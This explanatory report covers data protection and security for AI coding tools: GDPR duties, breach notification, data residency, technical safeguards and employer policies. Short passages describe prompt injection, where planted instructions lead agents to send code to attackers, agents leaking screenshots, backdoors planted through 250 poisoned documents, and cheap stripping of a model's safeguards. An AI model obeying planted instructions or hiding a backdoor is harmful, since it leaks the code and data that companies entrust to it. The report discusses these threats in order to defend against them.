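- follow the controller's documented instructions, including on transfers abroad
- bind its staff to confidentiality and keep the data secure
- obtain authorisation for sub-processors and hold them to the same duties
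- help the controller answer people's requests, deal with breaches and carry out risk assessments
- delete or return the data when the service ends
- provide evidence of compliance and allow audits.

Most customers give the vendor general authorisation to use sub-processors, and the vendor must then announce changes so that customers can object. A new model in a coding tool's menu can bring in a new sub-processor, so someone at the company has to read these notices. A small customer that objects may have little choice but to switch that model off or stop using the vendor.

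### If the vendor trains on the data

A vendor that trains its own models on customers' prompts is pursuing its own purpose, so the GDPR treats it as a controller for that training, even if the contract calls it a processor. The employer then needs a legal basis for giving the vendor the data, and the vendor needs one for training on it.

Vendors usually rely on "legitimate interest", which does not require consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains how to test this claim in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The vendor must have a real, lawful and clearly stated interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that people's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

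The last condition is difficult to meet for personal data in a prompt. The EDPB asks what people could reasonably expect, whether they have a direct link with the company doing the training, and whether the training improves the service for everyone or only for them. Mentioning the training in a privacy policy is not enough by itself. An online shop's customers have probably never heard of the company whose tool fixes the shop's software. A vendor could strengthen its case by replacing names and email addresses with fake ones before training, which the EDPB lists as a possible safeguard. The employer's position is weaker, since it can fix a bug without providing its customers' details to train a future model.

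The trained model may contain personal data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through ordinary queries. A regulator that finds the training unlawful can order the vendor to delete part of the dataset or, if that is not enough, the model.

This also affects companies that only use the model. If the model still contains personal data, they should make an appropriate check that its developer did not train it unlawfully, for instance by looking for a regulator or court finding against it. The EDPB expects a more detailed check where the risks are higher, so a coding tool that works on invented data should need a less detailed check than one that reads patient files.

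The Council's position on the Omnibus would confirm that companies can train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, provided people have a right to object. The European Data Protection Board and the EU institutions' own privacy regulator considered this addition unnecessary, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The right to object would do little for people named in a company's logs, because they cannot object to training they don't know about.

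### When the company needs a DPIA

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data a company uses. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, especially with new technology. The DPIA must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures against them. If the risk remains high, the company must consult the regulator before it starts processing.

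Using a coding tool does not automatically require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A games studio that uses invented test data and tracks tool usage only as team totals could reasonably decide it does not need one and record why. A hospital supplier whose coding agents can open logs from live patient systems almost certainly needs one, because Article 35 of the GDPR specifically mentions large-scale use of health data. If the vendor trains its models on the company's data, that strengthens the case for a DPIA in either company, because the data would then serve a second purpose and be harder to delete.

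National regulators publish lists of processing that requires a DPIA, and these lists differ. The Council of the EU's draft position of June 2026, set out in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would replace them with EU-wide lists and a common template. That would help a company with developers in several countries, which may currently have to check several lists for the same tool.

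### Sending data outside Europe

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A transfer is simplest if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately. Its decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, but the EU's highest court had struck down its two predecessors in 2015 and 2020.

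Many vendors therefore also offer standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms approved by the European Commission that bind the recipient to European standards. The company must assess whether the law of the destination country would prevent the recipient from complying with them. The UK has its own extension of the American framework and its own transfer contract.

One prompt can involve several transfers. A vendor's Irish subsidiary might receive it, an American company might run the model, and a contractor in India might answer a support request about it. If the vendor also trains on the data, the parties need the version of the standard contractual clauses written for two controllers. Training also makes the transfer harder to reverse, because the vendor may run the resulting model anywhere in the world.

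### What data residency covers

Some vendors promise data residency, meaning they store or process data in a chosen region. GitHub stores data in the United States by default. Since April 2026, enterprise customers with regional hosting have been able to keep Copilot's processing in the US or the EU, according to GitHub's *Copilot data residency in US + EU and FedRAMP compliance now available* (2026). This covers all generally available features, including inline suggestions, chat and agents. GitHub says in its documentation that Copilot then hides any model unavailable in the region.

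GitProtect, a company that sells backups for code repositories, points out that GitHub does not enforce regional processing for Copilot by default, so the customer has to switch it on even if its repositories are already in the region. GitProtect also lists data that GitHub may handle elsewhere, including some telemetry and log identifiers, billing details, support requests and certain security checks. Support requests matter because a developer might attach a log that the company wanted to keep in Europe.

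The region may also be larger than its name suggests. GitHub added data centres in Norway and Switzerland to its EU region from May 2026 (*EU data residency region expanding to include EFTA countries*, 2026). Norway has equivalent rules through the EEA Agreement. GitHub says the same of Switzerland, but Switzerland is outside the EEA and has an adequacy decision instead. Transfers to either country are lawful, but they would break a company's promise to a client to keep data inside the EU.

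Storing data in Europe doesn't prevent access from elsewhere. If a reviewer at an American company opens a prompt stored in Frankfurt, European regulators generally treat this as a transfer. A customer therefore needs to ask where the vendor and each model provider keep their safety logs and who can read them. American authorities can also order American companies to hand over data they control abroad. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French approval. Keeping data in Europe reduces the number of transfers a company has to justify, but it is weak protection against a foreign government.

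### Monitoring developers

Business plans also produce data about the developers. GitHub (2026) describes dashboards that show completion activity, editor use and how many lines Copilot suggested, added or deleted. Figures for a named developer are personal data, though totals for 200 people reveal little about any one of them.

The employer needs a specific purpose for using figures on individual developers' use of the tool, and has to tell staff what that purpose is. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because employees may not feel free to refuse. An employer can probably justify checking which accounts were idle last month, since it pays for each one. It would struggle to justify ranking developers by the number of lines they accepted, which is more intrusive and a poor measure of the quality of their work.

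Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act also protects employees by giving works councils, which employees elect to represent them, a say over technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A company with a works council will therefore normally need its agreement before introducing a coding tool that records individual use. If the company and the council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. An agreement might limit managers to team totals, ban the use of the data in appraisals, and specify who may open an individual's prompts after a security incident.

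In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts in a browser, so the employer could not see who had used the chatbot, when or for what. The ruling makes sense as a decision about monitoring, but it means that a business plan is more likely than personal accounts to require the works council's agreement, even though the business plan protects customers' data better.

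Developers can ask for a copy of the data their employer holds about them. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would let employers refuse requests that abuse this right for purposes other than data protection. A European Trade Union Institute study found that the proposal weakens employees' data rights, according to Turki (2026) in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. The Council's June draft instead required the employer to show abusive intent, which would make it harder to refuse a developer who wants the figures behind a poor appraisal.

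### A log pasted into a personal plan

Suppose a developer at an online shop pastes an error log into a coding tool on Monday evening. The log contains the names, email addresses and delivery addresses of 200 customers. The developer uses a personal plan with training switched on, and the shop forbids such plans. At 9:00 on Tuesday, the developer tells the security team.

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The developer was allowed to read the log but not to give it to this vendor, which has no contract with the shop, so the disclosure was unauthorised even though nobody broke into anything. In August 2024, after several organisations had reported that employees had entered personal data into chatbots, the Dutch regulator said that it treats such use as a breach if it violates the employer's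 rules. If the employer permits the use, the regulator sees no breach but warns that the use is often still unlawful.

The shop must notify its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. Weekends count towards the 72 hours. Under the EDPB's guidance, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The developer's account leaves little doubt that this has happened, so the shop has until 9:00 on Friday.

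The shop does not have to notify if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, which depends on what was in the log and what the vendor can do with it.

| Contents of the log | What the vendor does | Likely duty |
|---|---|---|
| Order numbers only | Training off, deletion confirmed | Keep an internal record |
| Names, email and delivery addresses | Training on | Notify the regulator |
| Health details, card numbers or working passwords | Either | Notify the regulator and probably the customers |

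The shop cannot verify that the vendor has kept the 200 addresses out of training, though it could argue that a well-known vendor is unlikely to misuse them. Notifying a regulator unnecessarily usually has milder consequences than failing to notify when the law required it.

The security team would first save a copy of what the developer pasted, so it can tell whose data was involved. The developer can then delete the conversation, switch off training and ask the vendor to erase the data. The shop may have to rely on the developer to do this, because the developer is the vendor's customer.

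The notification must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the shop's response, give the approximate number of people and records affected, and name a contact. The shop can send details later, but if it notifies after 72 hours, it must explain the delay. It must keep an internal record of the breach even if it decides not to notify. If the risk to customers is high, it must normally tell them as well. A software house that had pasted a client's records would have to inform the client without undue delay, and the client would then decide whether to notify.

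The personal plan also means the shop might never find out if the vendor is later hacked. A processor must report a breach to its customer, but this vendor is not the shop's processor.

The Council wants to extend the deadline to 96 hours (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects this to make very little difference to most companies, because their first reports have to be brief anyway. Under a more important change in the June draft, companies would have to report a breach only if it is likely to cause a high risk. The shop might then not have to report the 200 addresses, but it would still have to report leaked health records.

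### The same log in California

California would probably not require the shop to notify anyone, because names and delivery addresses alone do not fall under its breach law. The law covers a name combined with certain sensitive details, such as a Social Security number or medical information. It also covers an email address with its password. When the law applies, a company must tell the people affected within 30 days, with some exceptions. This deadline took effect in January 2026.

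California's rules on vendors are closer to Europe's. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to larger companies and those that handle a lot of personal data, requires a contract that limits what a service provider may do with that data. The provider may use it to improve the service it supplies to that customer, but not to perform services for someone else. A vendor that trained one shared model on every customer's prompts would struggle to stay within that limit. The act has also fully covered employees' data since 2023, so developers in California can ask to see the data a usage dashboard holds about them.

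## Which technical safeguards keep code private, and what do they cost?

A company can keep all its code away from vendors by running a model on its own servers, but it has to pay for the hardware and may get a weaker model. Cheaper safeguards remove sensitive material from prompts or limit what an agent can do, but none of them protects code completely. An agent can still publish a file by mistake when the model is self-hosted, so most companies need more than one safeguard.

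### Content exclusion

Content exclusion is a setting that tells the tool not to read or send chosen files. On Copilot's business plans, administrators list these files by path or pattern. For example, "**/.env" covers every .env file, and "/scripts/**" covers everything in the /scripts folder. Copilot's extension sends the repository's web address to GitHub, which returns the rules that apply. According to GitHub, Copilot then offers no inline suggestions in the excluded files and does not use their contents for suggestions elsewhere or for chat answers.

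Support for these rules has come later to agents. In late August 2026, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* still warned that neither the command-line version of Copilot (the CLI) nor the editor's Agent mode supported them. A few days later, GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced support in those two products.

| Copilot feature | Does it respect exclusions? |
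|---|---|
| Inline completion and ordinary chat in the main editors | Yes |
| Code review on GitHub's website | Yes |
| CLI and desktop app | Yes, since 2 September 2026 |
| Edit and Agent modes in editors | No, according to the August documentation |
| Cloud agent | The September announcement does not include it |

Reports that the CLI ignores exclusions are therefore out of date, but a company should assume that Agent mode still ignores them until its own testing shows otherwise. It could test this by putting a harmless, distinctive phrase in an excluded file and asking the agent what the file contains.

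Some information gets through even where exclusions work. The editor may send Copilot the type of data an excluded function returns, or the project's build settings. The rules do not cover symbolic links (shortcuts that point to another file) or repositories on remote file systems, and a new rule can take 30 minutes to reach an editor that is already open. Rules match files by name and location, so if a developer copies the pricing formula into notes.txt, the rule for the original file does not cover the copy.

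Exclusions cost nothing extra on a business plan, but developers lose the tool's help in the excluded files. The loss is small for client code that nobody is editing but large for an algorithm that developers work on every day. Credentials are better kept outside the project, in a separate store that supplies them to the program when it runs.

### Credential scanning and filtering gateways

A credential scanner looks for text in a known format, such as the fixed opening characters of an Amazon key, and for random-looking strings beside words like "password". It can run when a developer saves a change to the project, or before a prompt leaves the company. GitHub says Copilot's cloud agent scans the code it writes for credentials and tries to remove them. The scan protects the repository, but by then the agent may already have sent the model a password it read in another file.

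A company can check prompts by routing them through a filtering gateway, its own server between developers and the vendor. The gateway can replace a key with a placeholder, block a request that contains customer records, or refuse connections to tools the company has not approved. It must decrypt the traffic to do this, and it cannot read data that an app has encrypted separately, as ZCode did with its archives.

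Scanners are good at detecting keys with a standard format but often miss passwords like "autumn-harvest". They can't detect trade secrets, because a valuable function has no standard format. A gateway also adds a small delay to every request and needs staff to handle false alarms. If it keeps logs, they collect every developer's prompts in one place, which makes them a valuable target for intruders.

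### CodeCloak

A gateway could also disguise the code itself. In *CodeCloak*, Finkman Noah, Shapira and colleagues (2024) built a program that alters each prompt to reveal less while still getting a useful suggestion. They reasoned that much of the code in a prompt isn't needed to get one.

CodeCloak uses the prompt and cursor position to choose from 11 kinds of change to the prompt. For example, it can rename variables, delete lines, or replace the body of a function with a short comment describing what the function did. After each change, it either makes another or sends the result to the coding tool. When the suggestion comes back, CodeCloak restores the original names.

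It learned which changes to make by trial and error, on about 30,000 prompts from a simulated developer typing Python code. The researchers scored each attempt as follows, giving equal weight to usefulness and privacy:

score = ½ × (similarity of the new suggestion to the original one) − ½ × (similarity of the altered prompt to the original one)

The CodeCloak paper measured similarity with CodeBLEU, a scale from 0% to 100% that compares the wording, structure and data flow of two pieces of code. With the open model StarCoder, CodeCloak's altered prompts were 36.4% similar to the originals, and the resulting suggestions were 72.3% similar to those from the original prompts. Random changes left the prompts about as similar to the originals (35%), but the suggestions were only 49.2% similar. CodeCloak did equally well with another model, Code Llama, without further training.

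The researchers also measured how much ordinary prompts reveal. They simulated the writing of five small GitHub projects, each with three or four files, captured every prompt that the editor sent, and asked GPT-4 to rebuild the code. The rebuilt projects were 79.1% similar to the originals, which is good evidence that a vendor can reconstruct most of what a developer writes with inline completion switched on. With CodeCloak, similarity fell to 40.1%.

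The 40.1% similarity score doesn't measure the share of code that leaked. Two programs can score well above zero just because they use the same common structures, while a score could be low even though a table of prices leaked intact. CodeCloak doesn't distinguish valuable lines from the rest. Comments in the code may also explain in plain English how the company calculates a price, and that method may be the trade secret. An attacker who knew how CodeCloak worked might recover more than GPT-4 did with general instructions.

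The loss in quality seems modest. Ten experienced developers compared suggestions for 20 prompts without knowing which suggestions came from altered prompts. On average, they rated CodeCloak's suggestion at least as relevant as the original for 13 prompts, compared with only four when the prompts were changed at random. But the suggestions were at most 20 tokens long, and the researchers could not test Copilot because GitHub's policy forbids automated manipulation of it. The method would probably work badly for agents, which need the real body of a function to edit it.

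### Restricting what an agent can do

Agent restrictions limit which files an agent can open, which commands it can run and which addresses it can contact. Copilot's CLI works within the current folder and asks before it changes a file or runs a command. Copilot's cloud agent works in an environment that GitHub destroys after each session, and a firewall blocks its connections to unapproved addresses.

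The firewall is useful against prompt injection. If a planted instruction tells the agent to send the code to an attacker's server, the firewall can block the connection, and Copilot reports the address and the command in the pull request. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to enforce one list of approved addresses across all repositories and stop individual projects from adding to it, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Unless they do, each repository keeps its own settings.

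However, the firewall always allows the addresses that Copilot uses to work with GitHub, and by default it also allows sites from which agents download packages (GitHub). An agent could leak code through any of these addresses. In the PixelLeak case, agents published screenshots on GitHub itself, so blocking unfamiliar sites would not have helped. Limiting the agent's GitHub account to one repository and barring it from creating public ones would have been more effective. These restrictions reduce what the vendor receives in the prompt only by keeping the agent away from some files.

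Permission prompts take up developers' time and tend to become less effective with use, because someone who has already approved 50 harmless commands that day may not read the next one. A company can reduce the number of prompts by letting the agent work freely on a disposable machine that contains only one project and no live credentials. This takes longer to set up, but it does not depend on a tired developer noticing a bad command.

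### Private cloud deployment with customer-managed keys

A company that already trusts Amazon, Google or Microsoft with its code can use a model through its own account there. The coding tool sends prompts over a private network connection to that account, and the cloud provider runs the model. The company can encrypt stored prompts with a key it controls and can withdraw.

This arrangement can reduce the number of outside companies that handle the code by one or two, and it makes stolen stored data unreadable without the key. The cloud provider's systems still have to read each prompt, and the key doesn't help if an intruder takes over the company's own cloud account. The company also has to check whether the tool still passes requests through the vendor's servers, as Cursor's did. The model's storage rules still apply, including Anthropic's 30-day rule unless the customer has zero data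 retention (ZDR) or uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

Suggestion quality drops little or not at all, because the company can use the same models. The company pays for usage, storage and the engineers who maintain the connection, and it may lack features that run only on the vendor's own service.

### Running an open-weight model

A company can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. No vendor then receives the prompts, as long as the editor extension and any connected services do not send data out.

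The hardware cost depends mainly on the size of the model. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 GB and fits on one good graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB, so it needs at least seven processors with 80 GB of memory each, and more to handle developers' requests. Renting eight of these processors all year at $3 an hour each (an invented price) would cost about $210,000, or $4,200 per developer for a team of 50. For 500 developers, it would cost $420 each, if the same eight processors could handle their requests.

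The best open-weight models are no longer far behind the best cloud models, at least in some kinds of programming. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported one comparison in November. An American AI developer had found in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This suggests a gap of roughly five months in a difficult specialist skill. The finding is weaker evidence about everyday work such as fixing an invoicing system, and Anthropic had released stronger models in the meantime.

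Anysphere, which makes Cursor and competes directly with Copilot and Claude Code, built its flagship coding model, Composer 2, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anysphere trained the model further, but evidently thought it was a good enough starting point.

American open-weight models are weaker than Chinese ones, so a company that rules out Chinese models gives up some quality. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American one came tenth in a ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. To measure the loss, the company could give several models 50 bugs that its developers have already fixed and run the existing tests on the results. This would be a better guide than a public benchmark because the models can't have seen the fixes if the code is private.

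### The House report on Chinese models

In their report, the committees warn American companies against relying on Chinese open-weight models, but only some of the risks they cover concern code privacy.

If a developer uses a Chinese company's own online service, the code goes to that company, and the Chinese authorities may be able to obtain it. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, runs on servers in China, but anyone can run its R1 model elsewhere (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The committees said that a company makes it much less likely that its users' data will go straight to China if it runs the models on American servers (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Airbnb does this with customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

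Downloaded model weights are a file of numbers and cannot open a network connection by themselves. Files in some older formats can run hidden commands when opened, so a company should use a format that holds only the numbers. The model could still do harm through what it writes or through the tools an agent gives it.

One way this could happen is through a hidden backdoor. War on the Rocks cites research by Anthropic and a British government institute in which 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. Such a model can behave normally in tests and misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase. This weakness affects any model that learns from public text, wherever its developer is based. Bot Mutiny also reports that the committees cited research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically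 sensitive topics. A company can reduce both dangers by reviewing and testing the code and by blocking the agent's internet access.

The committees were also alarmed that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for an estimated $4,400, cutting its refusals of harmful requests from about 95% to 3–6%. Removing the safeguards makes attackers more capable without making a company's own copy of the model more likely to leak code.

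Depending on a model's developer is a commercial risk. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families. It told the committees that replacing one of them could take up to six months, though it could switch most other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for later versions, so DoorDash would have time to replace it.

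Customers may not know that they are using a Chinese model. Composer 2's origin became public only after an independent developer identified it. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees want an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and they recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These recommendations are not law, but a company that sells software to the US government has good reason to keep a replacement model ready.

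### NOIR

*NOIR* (Nguyen, Ton et al., 2026) proposes a compromise between cloud and local models. A language model processes text in a long series of layers called blocks. With NOIR, the company runs the first few and last few blocks on its own machines, and the cloud runs the many in between. The company sends the cloud embeddings instead of readable text, gets processed embeddings back, and turns them into code locally.

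Splitting a model this way gives almost no privacy by itself. In a test with CodeLlama-7B, the first block and the last four stayed on the customer's side. Because the model is public, the cloud provider has its own copy of those last blocks and can use them to decode the data it processes. This attack recovered the gist of 96% of prompts that contained no test cases, and of 99% of the generated code. In nearly half the cases, the reconstructed code also passed at least one of the tests that the original passed.

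NOIR therefore adds two secrets. The company goes once through the embeddings of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary and randomly swaps many of their numbers for those of other tokens, preferring similar values. It also gives every token a random index number, which stops the cloud from identifying tokens while the company trains its part of the model. The formal guarantee is that, for any two tokens t and t′ and any possible result O,

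Pr[M(t) = O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(t′) = O]

where M is the random swapping. If ε is close to zero, seeing an altered embedding tells the cloud almost nothing about which token it represents.

Earlier methods added new noise to every prompt, which made the generated code unreliable. NOIR always uses the same altered embedding for the same token, so the company can train its local blocks to work with the new vocabulary. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the first blocks mix each token with its context before anything leaves the company, so the same token looks different each time. They argue that this stops an attacker from decoding tokens by counting the most common ones, as codebreakers do with a simple substitution cipher.

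The reported loss in quality is small. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming problems, NOIR solved 38.7% on the first attempt, a drop of 1.77% from the original model. On two easier benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, it solved 76.7% and 77.4%. The customer's computing costs were about a tenth of the cost of running the whole model locally.

But these results compare NOIR with the small open models it was built on, which had seven or eight billion parameters. A company that switched from a leading cloud model would lose far more than 1.77%. A version built on a 32-billion-parameter model is also available and narrows the gap somewhat. Companies cannot use NOIR with Claude or GPT models unless the developers of those models share the first and last blocks. NOIR should also be slower over a poor connection, because each token it generates requires a round trip to the cloud.

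NOIR assumes that the cloud provider is "honest but curious": it runs the model correctly but tries to learn what it can. It also assumes that none of the customer's employees helps the provider and that the provider cannot run its own text through the customer's private blocks. These assumptions are reasonable for a large cloud company, but they exclude a dishonest insider.

### Confidential computing

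Confidential computing protects data while a cloud machine is using it. Without this protection, a provider's administrator could in principle read a prompt from the machine's memory. The processor prevents this by keeping the memory encrypted and decrypting data only inside a protected area that the administrator cannot open.

Before sending any code, the customer's software requests an attestation from the machine, a report signed with a key built into the chip. The report identifies the exact software running in the protected area. If that software matches a version the customer trusts, the two sides set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that area. If the provider has changed the software, the check fails and the customer sends nothing.

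Unlike NOIR, this method can work with a vendor's secret model, because the protected area hides the code from the provider without changing the prompt. Suggestion quality should therefore stay the same. The customer pays for suitable processors, loses some speed and has to check attestations.

The attestation shows which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the approved software writes prompts to a log outside the protected area, the encryption no longer protects them. Someone has to inspect the software at the start and after every update. The customer also has to trust the chipmaker, and an attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to bypass the protection. For most companies, this approach is worth considering for a few very sensitive projects once the cheaper safeguards are in place.

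### Matching safeguards to threats

The table applies to safeguards that the company has set up correctly. The third column covers credentials in prompts, and the fourth covers an agent tricked by planted instructions into sending code to an outsider.

| Safeguard | Vendor or cloud provider reads the code | Credentials reach the vendor | Agent leaks code to an outsider | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
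| Content exclusion | Protects chosen files, where the feature supports it | Protects known files | Helps only if the agent obeys it | No suggestions in those files |
| Scanning and gateways | Little protection | Stops recognisable formats | Can block some traffic | False alarms, staff time |
| CodeCloak | Reduces what prompts reveal | Replaces those it detects | No protection | Somewhat weaker suggestions |
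| Agent restrictions | Little protection | Helps if the agent cannot open the files | Strongest protection listed here | Interruptions, setup |
| Private cloud, own keys | Removes some companies, but not the cloud provider | Cloud provider still receives them | No protection | Cloud fees, engineers |
| Self-hosted model | Full protection | Full protection | No protection | Hardware, often a weaker model |
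| NOIR | Strong, if its assumptions hold | Strong, if its assumptions hold | No protection | Limited to open models |
| Confidential computing | Strong, if the software is sound | Strong, if the software is sound | No protection | Special hardware, checking |

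## What rules have organisations adopted, and do employees follow them?

Several large employers that banned AI tools in 2023 now pay for them and set conditions on their use. The conditions usually name the permitted tools and accounts, and some also depend on the type of data or the employee's job. Many employees break such rules. They seem to use personal accounts less at work as employers have bought licences, but in a large measurement published in January 2026, almost half of the people using AI at work still used a personal account.

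The table gives an example of each main type of rule and a gap that it leaves.

| Type of rule | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Bank of America prohibited ChatGPT for business use in 2023 | Employees can use their own phones and accounts |
| Approved tools and plans only | Washington State University approves Copilot through licences it manages | Sensitive code can still go to the approved vendor |
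| Limit by type of data | Nvidia kept Claude Fable 5 to less sensitive work | Developers have to recognise sensitive code |
| Limit by role | Goldman Sachs reserves outside coding tools for engineers | Engineers can still send the bank's own code |
| Duty to review and disclose | Linux kernel contributors must check AI-written code and name the tool | The project depends on contributors' honesty |
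| Ban on AI-written contributions | Gentoo refuses content made with AI tools | Nobody can reliably detect such content |

### From bans to licensed use

By late February 2023, before Samsung's leak made the news, Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo had banned ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Are Cracking Down on AI-Powered ChatGPT* (2023). Bank of America added ChatGPT to a routine reminder about unauthorised apps such as WhatsApp. American regulators had fined the bank and several rivals the year before because staff discussed business on apps whose messages the banks did not keep, so Bank of America may have been worried about record-keeping as well as leaks.

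In May, Apple also restricted ChatGPT for some employees and asked them not to use GitHub Copilot, Fortune (2023) reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Apple feared that staff would accidentally upload confidential information, which is easy to do with a tool that sends code automatically.

*Apple tightens the purse strings on employee AI use* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Apple cut some engineers' daily AI budgets from $300 to $200 in October 2026, even as it expanded its use of AI at work. An engineer who spent $200 on each of 20 working days would still cost Apple $4,000 a month. The cap doesn't show which code Apple lets the tools read, but a company with budgets this large has clearly changed its position since 2023.

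When the banks banned ChatGPT, OpenAI had no business version to sell them. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise with a promise not to train on customers' data, which gave companies a version they could approve. By June 2025, Goldman Sachs had gone from banning ChatGPT to offering an AI assistant to the whole firm. According to Fortune (2025), the assistant gave staff access to several AI models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan also offered internal tools.

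### Goldman Sachs limits coding tools to engineers

Goldman later let traders and bankers use coding agents too, but reversed that decision in October 2026. Updated internal guidance restricts Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools to the bank's engineers and "strats" (staff who combine trading, quantitative research and programming), according to State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. All staff can still use the in-house assistant, so the restriction applies to outside agents that can write and run code by themselves.

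Goldman's traders had used AI agents to monitor clients' trading, model market positions, and prepare text and graphics. As recently as July, the bank's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, had praised such "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and AI writes it. The traders then passed their programs to the bank's engineers to improve.

Goldman introduced the restriction after a review of productivity and risk, and did not link it to any incident. Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, adds that the bank did not say which risk was decisive, and suggests some plausible ones. Traders might expose confidential client information or run unchecked machine-written code. A home-made program that gathers data from many folders could also give traders information that the bank must keep from them, such as what its advisers know about a client's planned takeover.

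Cornelißen considers the restriction crude, because the bank could deal with these risks through compulsory code review, isolated test environments and narrower access rights. This is a fair criticism, but a trading desk may have nobody qualified to review code. The restriction also does little to keep Goldman's own software secret, because the engineers work on the bank's most valuable code and can still send it to a vendor. It makes more sense as a way to limit unchecked programs and the exposure of client data.

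Goldman had already removed Claude from its internal AI platform for bankers in Hong Kong in April 2026, after a strict reading of its contract with Anthropic. ChatGPT and Gemini remained available there. teiss reported that Anthropic did not list Hong Kong among the markets where it officially offered its services. A multinational that approves a tool at headquarters may therefore have offices where the vendor's terms do not permit it.

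### The German and French guidance

In October 2024, the French and German national cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, published an early model for company rules, *AI Coding Assistants*. It recommends that companies prohibit uncontrolled access to cloud tools for business software, for instance through employees' private accounts. It also advises them to offer developers an approved alternative, such as a securely configured company account or an open model on the company's own servers. If companies offer no alternative, the agencies expect more "shadow IT", meaning technology that staff use without their employer's approval.

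The agencies' central recommendation is to give employees clear guidelines on which tools they may use "with what data for what purposes". A company could apply this by allowing an approved agent on its ordinary code, requiring a client's consent before the agent opens that client's code, and keeping credentials away from the tool. The agencies also class detailed descriptions of a company's infrastructure as sensitive. This is useful because many firms now store the layout of their servers and networks as code, which an intruder could use to navigate them.

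Before introducing a tool, management should carry out a risk analysis that covers how the company stores its credentials and how it will prevent them from leaking. The agencies suggest a trial period with measurable goals, such as limits on the security team's workload. If developers produce more code, the people who check it need similar tools or more colleagues.

ANSSI and BSI want developers to check and understand the code the tool generates. They say that marking AI-generated passages and recording which tool produced them might also help security testers and outside auditors. They add that programmers should still be able to work without the assistant, for instance during an incident.

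Most of the agencies' guidance still holds. Its main gap is agents, which it covers only briefly as "extensions" that can act on a programmer's behalf. The agencies advise companies to limit such extensions and examine how they interact with development and live systems. A firm that adopted the guidance in 2024 would now need more specific rules on agents' commands, network access and publishing. It would also need a separate rule on open-source licences, which the agencies deliberately left out because they considered only security.

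### Guidance from Britain and a university rule

The British government's guide to coding assistants for its own developers, *AI Insights* (updated December 2025), also warns senior officials that banning or delaying these tools could reduce productivity, make developers less happy and lead to unregulated use. It strongly recommends using only business contracts or local open-source models, because most free and personal versions record prompts for training. Officials must also check whether experimental features have different terms that allow data collection.

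The guidance tells developers never to handle live data or credentials in the environment where they write code, since an assistant may upload whatever is open there. It also tells them to commit only changes they understand, keep those changes small, and have at least one human colleague review code before merging it into the main version of a program. These are standard practices in software development, which makes the rules easier to enforce. A team can set its code host to reject any change without an approved review, but it has no comparable way to check what someone typed into a chatbot at home.

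Some of the advice suits a government better than a company. The guide encourages teams to publish their code, which leaves them little to keep secret, but a firm with a valuable pricing algorithm can't do the same. The guide also suggests that the added risk should be acceptable if a trusted provider such as GitHub already stores the private code. This argument is weaker now that Copilot users can send prompts to models at several companies from one menu. Despite the update, the guide still relies on a 2023 survey and on models such as GPT-4, so it is more useful on contracts and code review than on agents.

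Washington State University's rule is much narrower and responds only to GitHub's decision to train on data from personal Copilot plans. WSU approves Copilot only through Business or Enterprise licences that the university manages. The rule covers code the university owns and sponsored code, to which an outside funder may have its own claim. WSU also encourages people to check which Copilot plan they are using.

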